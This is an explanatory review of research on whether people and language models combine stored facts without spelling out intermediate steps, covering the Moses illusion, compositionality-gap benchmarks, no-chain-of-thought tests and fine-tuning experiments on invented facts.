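People can overlook a false statement when it sounds plausible. Erickson and Mattson showed this in 1981 by asking, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answered "two", although the Ark in the Bible is Noah's. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) note in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* that Erickson and Mattson afterwards tested whether participants knew the original facts, and excluded the questions where a participant didn't. Far fewer people make the mistake when the question names Nixon instead of Moses.

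In 2004, Park and Reder attributed the illusion to *partial matching*. People roughly compare a question with what they have stored, and if the overlap is large enough, they answer without checking each word. Moses and Noah are both male leaders from the Old Testament, so the question about Moses overlaps enough for people to answer it. Nixon has too little in common with Noah, and the mismatch prompts people to look more closely.

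Beucler and colleagues studied what people answer before they have had time to think. They gave 100 American adults 20 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong word, such as Snow White in place of Cinderella in a question about the glass slipper. The options were the answer to the original question, another wrong answer, "Don't know" and a statement that the question could not be answered in that form. The instructions warned that some questions were impossible to answer and gave an example.

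Participants answered each question twice, in what psychologists call a *two-response* design. They had to give the first answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses on a grid. The time limit and the memory task leave little capacity for deliberate thought. Participants then saw the question again and could take as long as they liked to answer.

A second experiment with another 100 people cut the limit to four seconds and used a harder pattern. In a third, 200 people answered some questions in a hurry and others at leisure. About half of these people saw wrong words that matched the right ones less closely, such as Goliath instead of Moses. The table shows how often people correctly said that an altered question could not be answered.

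| Experiment | Wrong word | Correct when hurried (%) | Correct with unlimited time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Close match | 20 | 36 |
| Second, stricter limits | Close match | 13 | 34 |
| Third | Close match | 14 | 30 |
| Third | Looser match | 29 | 47 |

Lack of knowledge explains few of these errors. With unlimited time, people in the first experiment got 92% of the unaltered questions right but missed 64% of the altered ones. Speckmann and Unkelbach, whose 2021 study supplied the questions, had also tested whether each participant knew the original facts. When they excluded questions about facts a participant didn't know, the rate of illusions fell only from 54% to 52%.

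The Moses question requires only one fact, so the illusion isn't a failure to chain. It does show that people who know a fact can answer without using every part of the question, since they may still answer "two" when Moses replaces Noah. In a question that requires chaining, someone who doesn't check a name closely at one step could carry a fact about the wrong person into the next.

### Correct answers given in a hurry

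Psychologists have often explained the Moses illusion by saying that fast intuition supplies the wrong answer and slow deliberation corrects it. Some evidence supports this. People fall for the illusion more often while doing another task, and those with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds, spot the wrong word more often. But if people could only answer correctly by correcting their intuition, their hurried answers should almost never be right.

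In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Beucler and colleagues report that, across a range of logic and arithmetic problems like this one, people who ended up with the right answer had often already given it when they first had to answer quickly.

The same happened with the Moses questions, though less often. Among people who gave at least one correct final answer, an average of 46% of those answers had already been correct in the hurried stage of the first experiment, and 28% under the stricter limits of the second. Some of these early correct answers may have been lucky guesses. In the hurried stage of the second experiment, people chose the unrelated wrong answer on about 8% of the altered questions. If guessing led them to "can't be answered" just as often,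 it would account for more than half of the 13% they got right. By the same calculation, guessing would account for about 4% out of the 20% they got right in the first experiment, so it can't explain most of the correct answers there.

People who fell for the illusion also seemed to sense that something was wrong. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 72% in a hurried wrong answer, compared with 90% in a correct answer to an unaltered question. Beucler and colleagues infer that "Noah" comes to mind to some degree even in people who answer "two". The drop was smaller when people gave a wrong answer both times, and in the first experiment it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded "don't know" answers. Replacing Moses with Goliath made people more accurate but did not clearly change the confidence of those who were still wrong.

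These results are good evidence against the claim that people have to stop and think to be right. They are weaker evidence against the claim that people go by plausibility, because noticing that Goliath doesn't belong on the Ark is itself a judgement of fit. When hurried, people spotted the looser matches about twice as often as the closer ones, as partial matching would predict. Quick answers don't rule out chaining either, since Shing and colleagues' participants linked two newly learned pairs in less than five seconds.

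### When people chain, and what a "no" can show

People seem most likely to chain facts when they have no easier way to answer. In experiments by Murphy and colleagues, students chained when they had memorised separate sentences about meaningless names, but stopped when a picture or a shape gave them the answer. Questions about real things usually offer some help of this kind, but people still need a specific fact to choose between two plausible answers or to judge a pair that is neither very similar nor very different.

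People have little reason to go that far with the laptop question, because the mismatch between Aristotle and a laptop is obvious and points to the correct answer. Anderson (1983) observes that people answer some questions in under a second without noticing any steps, but can report a series of inferences for others. If a person immediately says "no" to the laptop question and mentions the dates only when asked, the answer doesn't show whether they used the dates without noticing or worked them out afterwards to justify it, as people do with the pigeon.

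A question is more informative when plausibility and the facts disagree, as in "Did Julius Caesar eat tomatoes?" Eating tomatoes seems plausible for an Italian, so a person who answers by plausibility should say "yes", while a person who chains the facts should say "no", because tomatoes reached Europe only after Columbus and Caesar had died some fifteen centuries earlier. People who know both facts and still say "yes" have not combined them on this occasion, though they may be able to. People who say "no" have not relied on plausibility alone, but they may simply have read that the Romans had no tomatoes.

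## Tests of language models on facts they already know

The question about Caesar and tomatoes tests the ability to combine facts only in people who know both facts. Researchers can check for that knowledge more easily in a language model than in a person, because they can ask about each fact in a separate conversation and the model carries nothing over between them. They usually can't check how the model learned the facts, so they have to choose questions that are hard to answer with shortcuts.

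### The compositionality gap

The *compositionality gap* is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong although it answers each component question correctly. Suppose researchers ask a model for the capitals of the states containing 100 different cities. They also ask it separately which state each city is in, and what the capital of that state is. If the model gets both separate questions right for 60 cities, and the combined question right for 36 of those 60, the gap is

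(60 − 36) / 60 = 40%.

The other 40 cities don't count, because a model can't combine a fact it doesn't know.

Ofir Press and colleagues described the gap in 2022, when they tested GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often failed to combine facts they could state separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that newer models still often fail to do this. They used four tasks with 100 examples each, two about facts (such as the birth year of a book's author) and two about arithmetic and vocabulary. The gap was 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% in the largest, which is about 400 times the size. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the same generation that writes out reasoning before it answers.

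A measured gap can be too large if the model states a fact correctly when asked once but gets it wrong when the wording changes. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore asked about each fact in several wordings and counted it as known only if the model was right every time. This removed between 15% and 44% of the cases that a single check would have accepted. Without the stricter check, the models' failure rates would have looked 2.5 to 10 percentage points higher.

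Shortcuts have the opposite effect, because a model that reaches the right answer without the middle step is counted as having combined the facts. Yang and colleagues checked the questions of Press and colleagues against Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and found that for 85% of them, at least one document mentioned both the celebrity and the answer. This was true of every question about the capital of a celebrity's country. A correct answer to such a question therefore can't rule out a shortcut, though one shared document doesn't prove that the model used one.

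### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions, to minimize shortcuts. They started from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and chose pairs of fairly well-known facts that people rarely mention together. A typical question is who won a Nobel Prize in the year a certain person was born.

The researchers then removed every question whose first item and answer might have appeared together in the training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so the researchers instead searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections and dropped a question if any name for the first item appeared in the same document as any name for the answer. For one group of questions, they also dropped those for which Google found a page containing both. This extra check lowered the success rate by only 3% of its original value among the five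 models with enough questions left to measure.

A name can also reveal the middle item. For example, it is easy to guess which country the University of Washington is in, so a two-hop question about that country's anthem is almost a one-hop question. Yang and colleagues asked two language models to guess countries from names alone, and dropped a question if either model guessed correctly.

The researchers next removed, separately for each model, every case in which the model still gave the correct answer when the question left out information needed to work it out. For example, Qwen 2 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly answered that Albert Einstein won the physics prize for the year in which Turid Balke was born. But it also answered Einstein when the question left out Balke's birth and referred only to "the year". It may simply have named the most famous winner,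 so its correct answer doesn't show whether it combined the two facts.

Finally, they dropped answers in which the model wrote the middle item before the answer, because that is no longer latent reasoning. They also dropped answers that listed several candidates. To measure the effect of all the filters, they made a second, unfiltered set with nearly the same mix of question types. Success rates on that set were about three times as high on average.

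### Countries and years as the middle item

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on SOCRATES. They report how often a model answered a combined question correctly when it knew both facts. This rate is 100% minus the compositionality gap. The table shows the rate for the two best models, which had to answer without writing any steps.

| Model | Middle item is a country (%) | Middle item is a year (%) | All questions (%) |
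|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6 | 6.7 | 8.4 |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions have a year as the intermediate answer. Only 166 have a country, because countries appear in so many documents that the filters removed most of those questions. With equal numbers of each type, GPT-4o would have averaged about 45%. A single score for two-hop reasoning therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers included.

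When GPT-4o wrote out its steps first, it got 92.8% of the combined questions right, and the models' scores depended less on the kind of middle item. GPT-4o knew the facts and could combine them, but when the middle item was a year, it could rarely do so without writing out the steps.

Yang and colleagues think that writing out the steps helps because it puts the middle item into the text. Once a model has written "1984", finding the host of that year's Olympics is no harder than answering a direct question about 1984. Two observations support this. In 96% of the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out its steps but failed, it had written the wrong middle item. When the researchers told it to think step by step only internally and hinted that it should work out the person's year of birth, it scored only 6.1%.

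The difference between countries and years is harder to explain. The researchers checked for easy guesses from names and for shared web pages, and neither is likely to account for it. They suggest that pretraining text may mention several facts about a country together, or combine them outright, more often than it does for years, which would give models practice in using countries as a middle step. They say nobody has tested this for pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* gives the idea some support, since its models could combine invented facts that appeared in the same training document, but not facts from separate documents. If the idea is right, the high scores for countries still reflect combining facts, but those facts are less isolated from each other than they look.

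The best evidence in the study that a model chained comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published all its training text, in order, along with copies of the model saved during training. Yang and colleagues could therefore confirm that the first item and the answer had never appeared together. OLMo knew both facts at some point, and didn't seem to be guessing, for 110 questions. It answered 13 of the combined questions correctly at some point, and began to answer 12 of those correctly only after it had learned both facts. This order is what we would expect from chaining, because a model that had memorised the answer wouldn't need to learn the separate facts first. Thirteen cases are few, but they show that ordinary pretraining can produce some chaining even in a small model.

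Both intermediate results in the question about Aristotle and the laptop are dates, and a model only has to compare the two years. SOCRATES requires a model to use a year to look up something else, so its low scores for years don't show that models would struggle with the laptop question. Yang and colleagues left out comparisons because a model can too easily guess an answer that has only two possibilities.

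### Questions that pass a number from one fact to the next

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions from a newer dataset, in which a number links the two facts. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. People have little reason to write about Tesla's age and radon together, so word association helps little in answering the question.

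Each question in the dataset starts with a fact that gives a whole number, such as an age at death, an atomic number, or the number of seats a state has in the US House of Representatives. That number then identifies an element, a state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of an award in a certain year. Longer questions add steps, such as finding the state's official flower.

The designer chose question types with so many possible answers that a model would score under 5% by always giving the most common one. The same limit applies to the intermediate numbers and names, so a model can't easily guess part of a chain. The designer also avoided phrases that almost name the intermediate item. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him, in which case the question has one fewer hop than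 it seems to.

Models had to give only the answer, without writing out any steps. The table shows how three of them did, including the effect of *filler tokens*, which are extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that carry no useful information. Here they were the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question.

| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17 | 5 |
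| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60 | 34 |

On four-hop questions, every model in the test scored at or near chance. Since guessing can yield up to 5%, GPT-4's results are weak evidence of any chaining, and so is Opus 4's 7% at three hops. Apart from its four-hop score, Gemini 3 Pro's results are far too high to come from guessing. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so the test's designer supplied the start of the answer and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning could still have inflated the scores, but the designer put the chance that it inflated them by much at a little under 10%.

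Missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that did worse than Opus 4 on these questions, answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly. It also got 96.8% of the combined questions right when it could write out its reasoning.

The scores also fall faster than they would if each hop had the same independent chance of failing. In that case, Gemini 3 Pro's 60% at two hops would mean a success rate of about 77% per hop, giving about 46% at three hops and 36% at four. It actually scored 34% at three and close to zero at four. The questions at each length aren't perfectly matched, but the pattern suggests that these models run out of layers in which to take successive steps.

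The reason filler helps is less clear. The model runs all its layers for every token it reads, so 300 more tokens mean much more computation. But the number of layers stays the same, and in an ordinary transformer a result from a late layer can't return to an early one unless the model writes it out as text. Filler may give the model more token positions at which to attempt each retrieval, but the scores alone can't confirm that. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler. A model reads from left to right, so when it starts reading the question a second time, it has already processed the whole question once.

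How well known the facts are also matters, but the effect differs between models. On a smaller set limited to elements and the order of the states, which the designer expected models to know best, Opus 4's two-hop score with filler rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

### Recalling facts side by side

The same project included questions closer in form to the one about Aristotle and the laptop. To answer them, a model must recall several numbers, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades to the Holy Land, and add them. The lookups are again independent, but the last step adds numbers instead of comparing dates.

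Models are much better at two-number sums. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of them right with filler, and Opus 4.5 got 86% after reading each question five times. The answers are whole numbers with many possible values, so lucky guesses can't account for much of this accuracy.

The designer then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds a lookup that can't begin until the model has the total. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 36% and Opus 4.5's to 7%. The second set also left out facts about atomic numbers, but the models had found sums with those facts about as hard as the others, so this difference can't explain much of the drop.

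Two questions that the AI researcher Leo Gao posed in January 2023 show the same contrast. He chose them to test his expectation that future models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. The easier one asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Leonhard Euler's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 never answered it correctly in 128 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it.

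Models also did better on sums of several facts than on chains with the same number of hops, although the difference was smaller than the designer expected. Even when Gemini 3 Pro missed the exact total, it was usually close. When it had to recall and add six numbers, it came within 10 of the right answer 75% of the time, and half of the right answers were 288 or more. Approximate recall would be enough for the laptop question, since an error of several centuries in Aristotle's dates wouldn't change the answer.

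Yu and colleagues tested whether small open models can compare two dates they know. They asked questions such as whether the telephone or powered flight came first, and tested each model only on questions for which it reliably knew both dates. On the simplest questions, where the events were more than 50 years apart, Qwen3-8B got all 17 right and Qwen2.5-7B got 22 of 25. DeepHermes-3, a model of similar size that knew the individual dates just as reliably, got only 10 of 19, which is about what it would get by guessing. Knowing two dates therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can put them in order, even if the dates are far apart.

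Yu and colleagues also asked about more events, such as which of four events came after a fifth, or what order all four came in. Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% of questions with two events, 70% with four and 81% with eight. Part of this rise comes from a change in the task, because a model has a one in two chance of guessing which of two events came first but only a one in 24 chance of guessing the order of four. The type of question also made a large difference. With four events, Qwen3-8B failed 38% of the questions about what came after a given event but 93% of those that asked for a full ordering.

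The standard instructions let the models write up to four sentences before answering, so these results don't measure purely latent reasoning. Allowing much longer written reasoning corrected 70–75% of Qwen3-8B's failures. Most of its mistakes therefore came from reasoning too briefly rather than from an inability to relate dates.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, a researcher tried similar questions on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered each of the 24 prompts at least 20 times, giving 540 answers per model. The researcher instructed the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning. The researcher had made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

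In one series of questions, each new version replaces a place name with a description. In the shortest version, the model has to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's international airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The next version replaces Belgrade with the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube. The third replaces the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and the last replaces Ulm with the city where Albert Einstein was born.

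| Starting point of the question | Steps | Astra correct (%) | Sol correct (%) | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Astra's accuracy falls unevenly as the question gets longer. The difference in accuracy between the Danube and Ulm questions could easily be chance, or the step between them may lower accuracy only slightly because Ulm is so closely associated with the Danube. Adding the last step, Einstein's birthplace, cut the score by two thirds, even though Astra has almost certainly learned this famous fact. As with Gemini 3 Pro, the likely reason is that the model had little capacity left for another step.

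The 20% at the bottom of the table is weak evidence that Astra can complete six steps. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so guessing among the seven corresponding elements would be right about 14% of the time. But guessing can't explain the higher scores, and Sol's scores near zero suggest that models don't pick the right answer by default.

A longer description doesn't always make a question harder. Another prompt asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra always got this right and Sol never did. Astra also made no mistakes when the question described sake as the national drink of a country with a red disc on its white flag. Astra may find the added steps easy, or the flag, the drink and the grain may together suggest the right word by association. The trials can't separate these explanations.

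The researcher presents these tests as an informal study. Asking one question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but gives little evidence of how many similar questions it could answer. Still, Astra's improvement over Sol is too large and too consistent to attribute to luck. One possible cause is that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once, so it has more chances to look up a fact after an earlier step has produced its result.

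### Chains supplied in the prompt

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a test with even longer chains. The questions required following up to ten links without writing any steps. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, got 63% right. Astra's instructions put more emphasis on answering immediately, but the difference in wording is unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

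Following links given in the prompt is a different skill from answering the Belgrade question. A model needs no knowledge of the world to do it, because it only has to find an item in the text and copy what is next to it. Every layer can use the text, whereas a fact from pretraining is available only in the layers that store it. A model can also join neighbouring links while it reads the prompt, so ten links can take fewer than ten successive steps.

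Opus 4.5 combined facts much better when they were in the prompt than when it had to recall them. The designer of the number questions gave it tables listing every possible result for each hop, such as each year's Nobel Prize winner. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. From memory, it scored below Opus 4's 31% on two-hop questions and near chance on four-hop questions.

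Small models can fail to combine facts even when they are given them. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B invented facts about family relations, positions and numbers, and asked it 165 questions that required combining them. The model answered all the component questions correctly in only 36 cases. They report that it got the combined question wrong in 89% of those cases, although their results for the separate question types add up to 28 wrong answers out of 36, or 78%.

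Filler made no difference to Astra's lookups, which were already perfect. Adding 500 numbers after the question raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%, but adding as few as ten lowered its accuracy by about 14 points on a set of strategy questions with numerical answers. Filler therefore seems to help only on some kinds of problem, and a model's score with or without it isn't a fixed measure of how many facts it can combine.

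## Tests of language models on new facts taught one at a time

Researchers can rarely prove that a model's training data never combined two particular natural facts, but they can avoid the problem by inventing facts and teaching them to the model through fine-tuning. The earlier training data can't show whom an invented person married, where the spouse was born or how the two facts combine. If each fact also appears in its own fine-tuning document, a model that reliably answers questions combining them must have put them together itself.

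In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses the title's phrase to mean reaching a conclusion through reasoning that doesn't appear in the model's context. In a 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, he described two ways this might happen. The model could retrieve the separate facts and combine them when it reads the question, or it could combine them during training and later retrieve only the result. Psychologists are also unsure whether people combine memories when they are tested or while they are learning.

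### Teaching a fact in many wordings

A model can memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model learned to predict the details of invented biographies with over 99% accuracy. After training on questions about half of the people, it answered almost no questions correctly about the other half. It did better when the biographies had presented the same details in varied forms.

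Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They asked how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather, without mentioning German. The model answered correctly about 0% of the time when the training data only repeated the same descriptions, but it succeeded when they reworded each description in 300 ways. It still beat the 2% that GPT-3 scored without fine-tuning when rewordings made up only a tenth of the examples.

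In a two-hop version, the prompt named only the invented company that made Pangolin, and the model had to learn from separate documents who made Pangolin and how it answers. Berglund and colleagues report partial success. Evans said in his talk that the scores were above chance but dramatically worse than with one hop. Comparing the scores with 2% may overstate the model's success, because after learning seven ways of answering it could pick the right one at random about 14% of the time.

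### Two invented facts in separate documents

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) designed a stricter test using 693 invented sets of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The combined question is where Russ's spouse was born, so Hay is the bridge entity. The researchers wrote each question and answer in 30 wordings.

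The training data included both separate facts from every set. For 450 sets, it also included the combined question, answered with written steps in some examples and without them in others, to encourage the models to learn a general way of combining facts. The models were then tested on the combined questions for the other 243 sets, whose facts had appeared only separately in training.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on separate facts. All four recalled the facts well, and Llama recalled them perfectly. On new questions that combined these facts, all four did well when they wrote out the steps but scored at chance when they had to answer immediately.

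The researchers checked the separate facts with the same questions they had used in training, so a model could have passed that check by reciting. The answers with written steps show that the models had learned the facts well enough to use them in writing, because the models had never seen the combined questions and couldn't have recited the steps.

Accuracy alone could hide a slight preference for the right city, so the researchers also measured *loss*, which is lower when a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the right city was nearly the same as on a random city from the test. Llama also stayed at chance when the researchers removed the examples with written steps and when they trained it only on the separate facts.

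### Two invented facts together

Llama's accuracy without written steps rose above zero when both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document. Accuracy stayed similar when the researchers put irrelevant details about the couple, such as their heights and love of climbing, between the two facts. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss remained better than chance.

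The same-document result is weak evidence of chaining, because a model that reads about Russ and then Showing in the same document can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ, without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

Llama also scored above zero without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts mixed with facts about ten other couples. But Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tend to guess at random when a prompt contains distracting premises. A small transformer that they trained on such problems also guessed at first, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy.

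### Attempts to make the models combine separate facts

The order in which a model stores facts could contribute to the failure, but it would not explain complete failure by itself if facts ended up in random layers. A model can look up Hay's birthplace only in layers after the one where it finds Hay. Balesni and colleagues point out that random placement would put the facts in the right order about half the time, so accuracy would be about 50%.

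They tested the idea anyway by teaching Llama the marriages with only layers 0–12 free to change, then the birthplaces with only layers 12–24 free to change, and then the practice questions with all layers free to change. They went through the three stages twice. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

They also added a training signal that encouraged the model to represent the spouse in an early layer while reading the combined question. In one version, that layer's internal state had to predict the spouse's name as the next word. In another, it had to resemble the list of numbers that the model starts from when it reads that name. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its accuracy didn't improve.

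Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents the spouse in two forms that don't match. Learning about Russ's marriage teaches it to produce the word "Hay", while learning about Hay's birthplace teaches it to respond to "Hay" in its input. The training doesn't teach it to use the first form in place of the second. Writing out the steps would solve this, because the model would read the name after writing it.

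### One new fact and one familiar fact

Balesni and colleagues later added a test in which only one fact was invented. For example, they taught models that a fictional person works at a certain real bridge, then asked which city that person works in. The models answered about 20% correctly on average when they didn't write out steps, though scores varied widely between types of question. Shi (2026) repeated the test in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, and Llama 3 8B got 17% of the two-hop questions right. It got 67% right when the question named the real bridge or other item directly, so it failed most of the two-hop questions for which it could give the second fact.

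Twenty percent is low, but it changed how Balesni and colleagues understood their results. In 2024 they had called the failure a "curse" and suggested that latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited in language models. They noted that such a limit would make AI agents easier to oversee, since the agents would have to write down their plans. In the revised paper, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, they conclude that models can combine facts without writing out the steps, and that an artificial set-up can make them look unable to. They also warn that success on natural questions may depend on facts that appeared together in pretraining.

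In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested OLMo 7B on questions in which a newly taught fact was either the first or the second step. To test the first step, for example, they taught the model that John Doe lives in Tokyo and asked which language people in his city speak. To test the second, they taught it that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and asked for the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple.

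The researchers ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave each one, with 0 for the most probable. They also repeated the training with some of the model's 32 layers held fixed. The table shows the average rank of the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Layers that could not change | New fact first | New fact second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
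| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no learning) | 9.3 | 9.5 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the new facts perfectly. Asking a model directly for a fact therefore can't show whether it has stored the fact where it can use it as a first or a second hop. The table also casts doubt on Balesni and colleagues' storage experiment, which may have stored the second fact in the wrong layers. They put the birthplaces in layers 12–24 of Llama, but OLMo, which also has 32 layers, could use a new fact well as a second hop only if its last eight layers were free to change. The two models may differ in this respect.

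Feng and colleagues' results show what fine-tuning can achieve under favourable conditions. The model combined facts only at certain *learning rates* (how much each training example changes the weights), and the researchers focused on the rates that worked most reliably. The model also chose from a list of answers, which is easier than producing one.

Feng and colleagues then investigated how a model might learn to use new facts this way. They assigned an arbitrary animal to each city, such as a tiger to Tokyo, and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe "dax" Tokyo, he "wug" the tiger. After training the model on examples of both, they taught it "dax" facts about new people and tested whether it could work out which animals those people "wug". It did much worse if it had been trained on all the animal statements before the city statements, although it had learned both equally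 well. They think a model learns to use a stored fact when it has already learned the fact and is then trained on something that follows from it. This can happen often in ordinary pretraining.

The new people in this test lived in cities that had already appeared in the model's combined examples. Balesni and colleagues' models were given no combined examples involving Hay, who appeared only in her own two facts.

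### How fine-tuning stores a fact

Shi's experiments support the idea of two mismatched forms. Shi taught models changes to real facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and then asked two-hop questions that combined the new fact with one the models already knew, such as who the new country's head of state is. The models recalled 97–100% of the new facts but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly, down from 51–54% on the same questions about the original facts. Many of the wrong answers were the new intermediate item, such as "Japan" instead of Japan's head of state.

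Shi tested whether the second hop still worked by *patching*, which means replacing an internal state of a model with one taken from another input. Shi recorded the original model's internal state as it read the new country's name in a neutral sentence, then inserted this state where the fine-tuned model was processing the description of that country. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions was between 21% and 28% before patching, depending on the training method, and about 55% after. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model could still do the second hop, but fine-tuning had not given it the first result in a form it could use.

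Shi then added a training signal that gave the model the same internal state after reading a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a certain person, as after reading the country's name. Qwen's accuracy on the two-hop questions rose from 30% to 71%, above the 54% it reached with its original knowledge. On Balesni and colleagues' half-invented questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 16% to 22% using Balesni and colleagues' own two training signals. Shi's signal comes close to training the first hop of the question itself, but Qwen did equally well on the three quarters of questions that described the intermediate item in words the training had not used.

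### Correct answers without a chain

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better at chaining than it is. Shi found this in MQuAKE, a set of questions for testing whether models can use changed facts. In 241 of the 300 two-hop cases for Qwen, the correct answer was the name that fine-tuning had taught the model to produce. For example, a model trained to say that John Doe is the mayor of London may answer "John Doe" when asked who is the mayor of the city containing Tower Bridge, because it was just trained to produce that name. Models with ordinary fine-tuning got 81–89% of such questions right. A combined score for these questions and ones where the new fact comes first can therefore look high even if the model rarely chains. Feng and colleagues' test is less open to this shortcut because they taught the model many names at once, and it had been trained to produce all the possible answers.

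A model may also link unrelated things. *Generalization or Hallucination?* reports experiments on five language models and attributes both their correct inferences and their invented claims to the same tendency to associate concepts. Suppose a model learns that several people in one town speak Welsh and own red cars. It may infer that a newcomer speaks Welsh, which is reasonable, and owns a red car, which isn't. So a correct answer about the newcomer's language wouldn't show that the model had applied a sensible rule.

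### Inferring a hidden fact from scattered evidence

Models did better at a different kind of inference, which Treutlein and colleagues tested in 2024. According to Evans, a model trained on many separate facts inferred the hidden structure behind them and could state it, without written steps or examples in the prompt. One such inference is identifying a city known only by a code name from its distances to other cities. Much of this inference can happen during training, because every new distance can push the model towards the same city. Success therefore doesn't show that the model can retrieve two facts and combine them when it reads a question.

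In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) asked which familiar facts a model can build on in this way. They took relations that models already knew, such as the continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe. They taught models the labels for some places without explaining the rule. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also give it for Munich.

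Across 70 relations and 11 models, success depended less on how well a model recalled the original facts than on how easily a simple classifier could read them from its internal state. The correlation between this measure and success ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across models, and from 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers accounted for recall, the size of the relation and how often its subjects appeared in pretraining text. Mehri and Schütze call facts *inert* if a model can recall them but can't build on them in a given task. Checking that a model can state each fact therefore doesn't show that it can use them.

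### Whether failing on new facts means a model can't chain

To conclude from a model's failures on fine-tuned facts that it does not chain facts, one must assume that models store fine-tuned facts much as they store facts from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues defended this assumption in 2024 by pointing out that the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "A is B" can't work out "B is A", affects facts from both kinds of training.

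Shi's results are strong evidence against the assumption. After Shi fine-tuned Qwen on facts it already knew, its accuracy on two-hop questions for which it knew both facts fell from 75% to 57%. When Shi added the extra training signal, accuracy rose to 89%. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model worse at chaining facts that it could chain before.

Invented entities also appear in unusually few facts. Texas appears in many, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, while Hay appears in only two. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that in small artificial set-ups, models could combine separately learned facts once the training data also included examples that mapped each bridge entity to itself. These examples add no information about the world, but they may teach the model to treat an entity as the same thing whether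 it is the answer or the subject. A complete failure without them therefore doesn't show that transformers can't chain facts.

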